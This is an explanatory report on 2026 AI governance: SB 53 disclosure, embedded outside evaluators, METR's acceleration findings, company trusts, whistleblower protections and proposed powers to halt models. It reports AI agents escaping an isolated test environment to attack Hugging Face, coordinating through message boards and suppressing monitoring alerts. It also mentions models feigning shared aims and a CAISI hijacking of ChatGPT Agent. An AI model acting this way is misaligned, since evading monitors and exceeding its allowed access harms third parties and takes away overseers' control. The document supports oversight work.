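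The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have produced since 2023, measures openness more broadly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them; and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, gathered the information for six that did not, and let companies respond before settling the scores.

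The companies' average transparency score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for an outstanding one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

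The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators. The researchers revised them for 2025 and made several stricter, so a company could lose points without hiding anything new. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Companies also became less willing to submit reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of those the team contacted agreed to do so, down from 74% the year before.

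The index appeared in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has worked. Many of the index's indicators also concern matters that SB 53 does not cover, such as water use and the pay of data workers, so a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

### Does disclosure lead to correction?

A disclosure leads to correction only if it is true and reasonably complete, someone can compare it with a standard, and someone who reads it can act on it.

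SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

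An honest report can also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently over long periods, so it relies on tests it thinks are good proxies. Readers need to know how good those proxies are to judge its conclusion. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish their risk evaluations but often describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

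#### Missing information and trade secrets

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time and may never have to report at all. In the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, KQED reports. The attack also shows how a true account can be incomplete, because more details emerged later. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had collaborated through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Outside investigators then found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the board and 700 had joined the attack.

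SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This compromise is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helped with a bioweapon test could help someone trying to make such a weapon. However, the law does not require anyone to check whether redactions are justified.

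xAI is testing how far trade secrecy can go. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used for training, including its sources and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so the state would be taking its property without compensation, and that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case proceeded, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show what it would lose.

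xAI has a real point about competition. A rival that knew exactly which datasets had improved a model could save a lot of money. But authors who want to know whether a company used their books, or patients worried about their records, need much less than a recipe. A high-level summary can answer them, and a regulator could examine the rest in confidence. The case for secrecy is strong against publishing everything and much weaker against telling anyone.

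#### Companies that write their own standards

SB 53 specifies which topics a company's framework must cover, but not what the company must promise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Two companies can both report "high" cyber risk and mean different things, and one may respond with stronger safeguards than the other.

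OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 led to an early dispute over SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded from the company's published framework that this rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

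Disclosure worked in the sense that the published framework gave the Midas Project its only standard for judging the release. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and assessed its own compliance, and its interpretation permitted the release. The law also creates a bad incentive for legally cautious companies to make few or vague promises, because breaches of precise promises are easier to catch.

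Defenders of the approach, including AEI, reply that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A legislature that fixed a list of tests in 2024 would now be requiring some obsolete ones. This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but an agency could keep minimum standards up to date, and California is now considering roughly that. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers.

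#### Readers with the power to act

People read the public documents. Besides the Midas Project, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks after it announced the Hugging Face attack. Their letter, which Iowa's attorney general joined, criticised the company for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Far fewer people read the confidential reports. SB 53 limits access to the summaries on internal use to Cal OES staff who need to know, so oversight depends heavily on whether those staff have the expertise to notice a problem. Cal OES may pass incident reports on to the legislature or the governor, but it doesn't have to.

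After the Midas Project's complaint, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Hugging Face disclosure had much larger effects. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the range of reportable incidents. OpenAI itself asked for amendments that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

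The recommendations arrived in November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, widen the range of incidents covered, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This slower route from disclosure to correction began when the victim of a hack noticed it and a company chose to speak about it. The process has taken four months, which is fast by legislative standards, but it has produced no new law yet because the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

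Companies may disclose less in future if their disclosures are used against them in court. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

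If voluntary disclosure mainly supplies evidence for lawsuits, lawyers will advise companies against it. The obvious remedy is to make disclosure compulsory, so that a company risks more by staying silent than by reporting. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement by Bonta that refers to 80 known incidents. A wider reporting duty would let the state learn of such cases routinely, instead of depending on what each company decides to publish.

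### What makers of brain devices must reveal

Implant makers tell their regulator far more than frontier AI developers do, but the public may not see that information. Before a US company tests a risky implant on people, it must give the FDA its trial plan and the results of earlier laboratory and animal tests. During the trial, it must report any unexpected serious harm linked to the device to the FDA and the study's ethics boards within 10 working days. The FDA generally keeps the application confidential and will not confirm that it exists unless the company has made it public.

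Trial registers are supposed to fill this gap. US law requires companies to register most device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and later to post results, but it exempts small feasibility studies, which early BCI trials usually are. Neuralink's first trial was not in the register when surgeons implanted its first patient in January 2024, though the company added it later. In May, Neuralink revealed that some of the implant's threads had pulled back from the patient's brain in the weeks after surgery, which reduced the number of working electrodes. Other researchers and prospective volunteers had good reason to want to know this sooner.

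A pivotal trial like the one Neuralink is preparing is too large for the exemption, but details of trials of unapproved devices normally don't appear on the register until the FDA clears or approves the device, unless the company agrees to earlier publication. Much more becomes public after approval. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each high-risk device it approves, and a searchable database of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that manufacturers report. There is no comparable database for frontier AI.

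Trial participants receive more information than the public. A consent form must describe the foreseeable risks, the alternatives to taking part, and how far the company will keep records confidential. A volunteer like T15 can learn a good deal about the surgery from the form, but perhaps little about later uses of his recordings, which the company may not have planned yet.

Buyers of consumer headsets usually get only a privacy policy. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a group that campaigns for legal protection of the brain, reviewed the policies and user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. It found that 29 appeared to have no meaningful limits on their access to customers' neurodata. The review examined documents, so it shows what the companies reserved the right to do, not what they did with the recordings. The review is also more than two years old, and the market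 changes quickly.

The review illustrates how disclosure can inform the public without restraining companies. The companies had published terms that gave them almost every right over users' data. Few buyers read such documents, and those who did could only accept the terms or do without the headset. In April 2025, however, three US senators cited the findings in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how companies handle neurodata.

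California has since made the notices more specific. Its consumer privacy law has treated neurodata as sensitive personal information since January 2025, so a company that collects it must disclose that it does so, why, whether it sells or shares the data, and how long it will keep the data. But the law applies only to businesses that exceed a certain size or trade substantially in personal data. A start-up with a few thousand headset customers may fall below every threshold, even if it holds a large collection of brain recordings.

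## Evaluators, company boards and whistleblowers

Almost everything a developer discloses under a law like SB 53 is its own account of its work. Outside evaluators and the developer's directors, trustees and employees may know enough to contradict that account. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030. Legislators dropped this requirement in September 2025, shortly before passing the bill, so outside checks in California still depend largely on developers agreeing to them.

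### What makes an evaluator independent

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Evaluators that fit this description can still differ greatly in how freely they work, and four questions bring out the differences:

- **Who chooses the evaluator?** A company that picks its own examiner can avoid a harsh one.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that needs the company's money has a reason to please it.
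- **What may it see?** Tests of a finished model reveal little about how the company trained it or what it did inside the company.
- **Who can stop it publishing?** A finding that only the company reads cannot inform anyone else.

Anthropic published its own list of conditions in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it wants evaluators to have expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise is a sensible addition, because an evaluator must be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. But Anthropic currently chooses the evaluator, and the list includes no condition on who should make that choice.

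### Government institutes and private verifiers

Governments appoint and fund the staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so a developer cannot replace them with friendlier examiners. Both institutes also answer to ministers or a cabinet secretary, and through them to voters. Their weakness is that they depend on developers for access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, and an institute that a company can turn away has reason to stay on good terms with it.

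OpenAI's account also shows how useful a government tester can be. CAISI's team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI was willing to publicise this result, but a voluntary agreement need not oblige anyone to publish a more embarrassing one.

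The FRONTIER Act uses private verification organisations, non-government bodies that check developers' safety claims. Supporters hope that these bodies can pay for scarce expertise and update their tests faster than a legislature can. In one version of this model, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify developers. The bill originally would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

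Verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. Europe has long experience of this with its notified bodies, which medical device manufacturers choose and pay. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

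A legislature could go further and have a public agency assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee. If developers choose their own verifiers, a verifier may be legally separate from them but still depend on them for its income.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay of 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation. The one-page accord does not explain how to carry out the evaluations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

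The companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate the terms in private. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

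Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. It gave the best terms to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. These agreements have narrower terms, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

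| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Most of what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
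| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Records and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
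| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The internal workings of models during training | Publishes lessons, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These two permissions at least let readers tell how much of an argument is missing.

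Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because METR's staff may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the six evaluators embedded there. This restriction protects secrets, but it also stops most of METR from checking the evaluators' reasoning.

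OpenAI's scheme falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

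OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, which is a fair defence of a pilot. But Mowshowitz also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about such compliance, and OpenAI interpreted its own framework and concluded that it had complied.

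Anthropic has also had its own model, Mythos 5, check a draft of the August 2026 risk report for omissions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgment of a conflict of interest. Mythos 5 had access that OpenAI's human assessors lack, and using it this way may be a good way to catch mistakes in a draft. But the review is not an independent evaluation, because Anthropic built the model and could ignore its findings.

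#### What refusing payment cannot solve

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could therefore keep operating after a dispute with a developer, but it would still need the developer's permission to investigate unreleased models.

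Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence of this. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information.

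METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. This pressure doesn't require any threat from OpenAI, and it will affect any evaluator whose next investigation depends on an invitation.

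Deep access also gives a small team more material than it can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn with deep access. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim.

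METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Its sources, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, the amount of code employees produced, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

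METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered figures as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 plausible. The main published evidence is an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. One person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further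 progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

In a separate review published the same day, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed employee survey.

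#### What the redactions hid

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster and so worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a better argument than ordinary trade secrecy, but, as with xAI's training data, it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to a public authority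 in confidence. Mowshowitz therefore supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

The assessment makes a strong case for giving evaluators access to unreleased models. Those models' scores make it hard to argue that progress had not accelerated much, which someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have argued. Anthropic also let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic had already planned to publish its own analysis.

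McCandlish stressed that this assessment was separate from the embedded scheme. The embedded scheme's terms are better for the public because Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of METR's work. Those categories could still cover the same kind of evidence, since the company regards information about computing power and training as sensitive. In Bovens's terms, METR supplied information and questions but could not impose consequences. Anthropic set the threshold, decided that it had crossed it, and will decide whether its response is adequate.

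### The Trust and the Foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI also claim that their own structures protect the public. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do this, which leaves out the members of the public who are supposed to benefit.

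Each company has therefore placed another body above its board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow to a majority of the board. The trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees now elect their successors.

In the recorded cases, the Trust has mostly used its power to appoint board members. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did its review at the invitation of Anthropic's managers.

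The Trust's independence from shareholders is also limited. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement allowed the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders to enforce it in court, but gave the public no such right.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints and can remove all the company's directors, although it then owned only about 26% of the shares. Its safety committee also has authority over releases.

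In November 2023, before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because it believed he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and many said they would follow him to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not make his removal last when the staff and investors on whom the company depended opposed it.

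State attorneys general can intervene if a charity neglects its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are both elected, obtained safety and governance conditions before they allowed OpenAI's restructuring. Voters therefore have indirect influence over the Foundation, though far less than if they chose the people who run it.

Trustees who answer to no electorate may still do a lot of good. Those without shares can resist investors, and they don't have to worry about the next election. But they resemble the imaginary regulator whose members appoint their own successors. If they decide that humanity benefits from a faster race to build powerful AI, people who disagree cannot replace them. Trustees also depend heavily on managers for information, so they need employees who can safely tell them what the managers leave out.

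### Who can blow the whistle

Employees often learn of a problem long before an evaluator or trustee does, but their employer controls their income and may control their savings too. Under OpenAI's former exit agreements, departing employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. Altman later said that in May 2024 OpenAI had removed clauses that required silence and allowed it to revoke stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

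SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, these employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

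Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on safety, among others. Late amendments removed them and limited the special protection to employees with safety responsibilities. An engineer outside the safety team who finds evidence that a model has escaped its controls may therefore not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is dangerous but legal.

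The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill many of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. They could report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if that failure broke no other law. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to make workers waive these rights. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now extends to breaches of the AI Act, is already broader in one respect because it covers shareholders and volunteers as well as contractors.

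#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, they said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni later said that in the week he left, outside assessors were negotiating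 for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have embarrassed it. Outsiders cannot tell how far each account is true without knowing what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches.

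SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is correct. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees, but METR is not among the recipients the law lists. They would have to show that they also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or a public authority, and that this contributed to their dismissal. The law protects employees who go to the government much more clearly than those who speak candidly to an evaluator their company invited in.

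A simple improvement would be to add accredited evaluators to the law's list of recipients. METR has proposed that developers let it interview staff in private, but this is of limited use if employees can lose their jobs over what they say. Employees who have read about the dismissals may reasonably decide to say nothing. OpenAI makes this problem worse by requiring assessors to involve the company when an unapproved employee contacts them.

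### Who checks claims about brain devices

Regulators check makers of brain implants more thoroughly than anyone checks frontier AI developers. In the United States, a company cannot choose its FDA reviewers. Manufacturers help pay for reviews, but the law sets the terms, and a company gets no refund if the FDA rejects its device. The FDA can demand the trial data and inspect the sites that produced them. In June 2023, shortly after allowing Neuralink to begin human trials, the FDA found problems with record-keeping and quality control at the company's animal laboratory in California. Direct access let inspectors find these problems, but the inspection would have been more useful before the FDA allowed the trials.

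The ethics boards that approve human trials are less independent. A company can often choose and pay a commercial board. And because the board's job is to protect participants, it may approve a trial without judging whether the company's public claims about its device are true. In Europe, implant makers still choose and pay their notified bodies, though under stricter rules than when PIP sold its implants.

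The weakest checks apply to what companies say before a device reaches the market. A company can announce how fast a patient types without sharing the recordings other researchers would need to test the claim. Academic teams usually publish their methods, and journal reviewers can question them, but the reviewers rarely meet the patient or examine the device. A better test is for a rival group to repeat the analysis, much as the study of timing shortcuts did for non-invasive decoding.

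The main US check on concentration headsets that need no FDA review usually comes after people have bought them, when the Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence for the maker's claims. In 2016 Lumos Labs paid $2 million to settle the commission's charges that it had deceived customers about the benefits of its Lumosity brain-training games. A headset maker that exaggerates faces the same risk, but buyers cannot tell whether anyone has checked its claims.

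## Approval before release and the power to stop a system

An independent evaluator can warn people about a dangerous model, but making a company hold it back takes legal authority. The strictest form of that authority is pre-release approval, which bars a company from selling or deploying a system until a public body agrees. Brain implants already need such approval, but most of the prominent proposals of 2026 would not require it for frontier models. Under those proposals, a company could launch a model unless an official intervened, so the launch would go ahead if the agency was slow or hesitant to act.

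### Degrees of authority over a release

US federal policy currently relies on voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous because it could help someone design a biological virus.

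On the same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory evaluation without a veto. Once the federal testing centre CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to launch and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. In a critique of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the less capacity CAISI has, the less this requirement would constrain developers.

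Anthropic (2026) published a rival framework eight days later, with a range of options to "block or deter" dangerous releases. A government agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found that models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

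The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk.

Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would bar every other federal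 agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. Requiring a judge's agreement is a sensible protection against a politically motivated shutdown. But the bill would give the government much less power than the June framework, which allowed for an agency that could impose remedies itself.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, relies on emergency orders. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

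The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to maintain a way to shut down their own models, because the department would have no switch of its own. Officials could start with a limited step, such as disabling one ability or reducing a model's computing power. Unintended AI conduct that caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage could trigger an order, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced it on 19 November as an outline, without the statutory wording that would determine how quickly an order took effect.

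None of these American proposals is law, and bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power under the AI Act to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. A provider that refuses faces fines. But the Act does not require providers to get the Commission's permission before they launch a model.

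### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose a US company has trained a model that exceeds every threshold in these texts. Two weeks before launch, its testers find that a simple trick gets past the safeguards, after which the model writes a working attack on an electricity grid. The flaw has hurt nobody yet, and the company's managers want to launch on time and fix it later. If each arrangement were fully in force, this is roughly what would follow:

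| | Who learns of it before launch | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House order** | The NSA and other agencies, if the company volunteered the model and they find the flaw or it tells them | Only the company | No timetable for stopping a launch |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | CAISI, if its evaluation finds the flaw | The company, on CAISI's advice | CAISI must finish by a legal deadline, or the launch can go ahead |
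| **Anthropic's June framework** | The independent evaluator, if it is examining this model | The agency, or a court at its request | Depends on the option lawmakers choose; possibly at once if the danger is imminent |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The licensed evaluator, then the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | Up to 72 hours for the evaluator's referral; an order takes effect on delivery |
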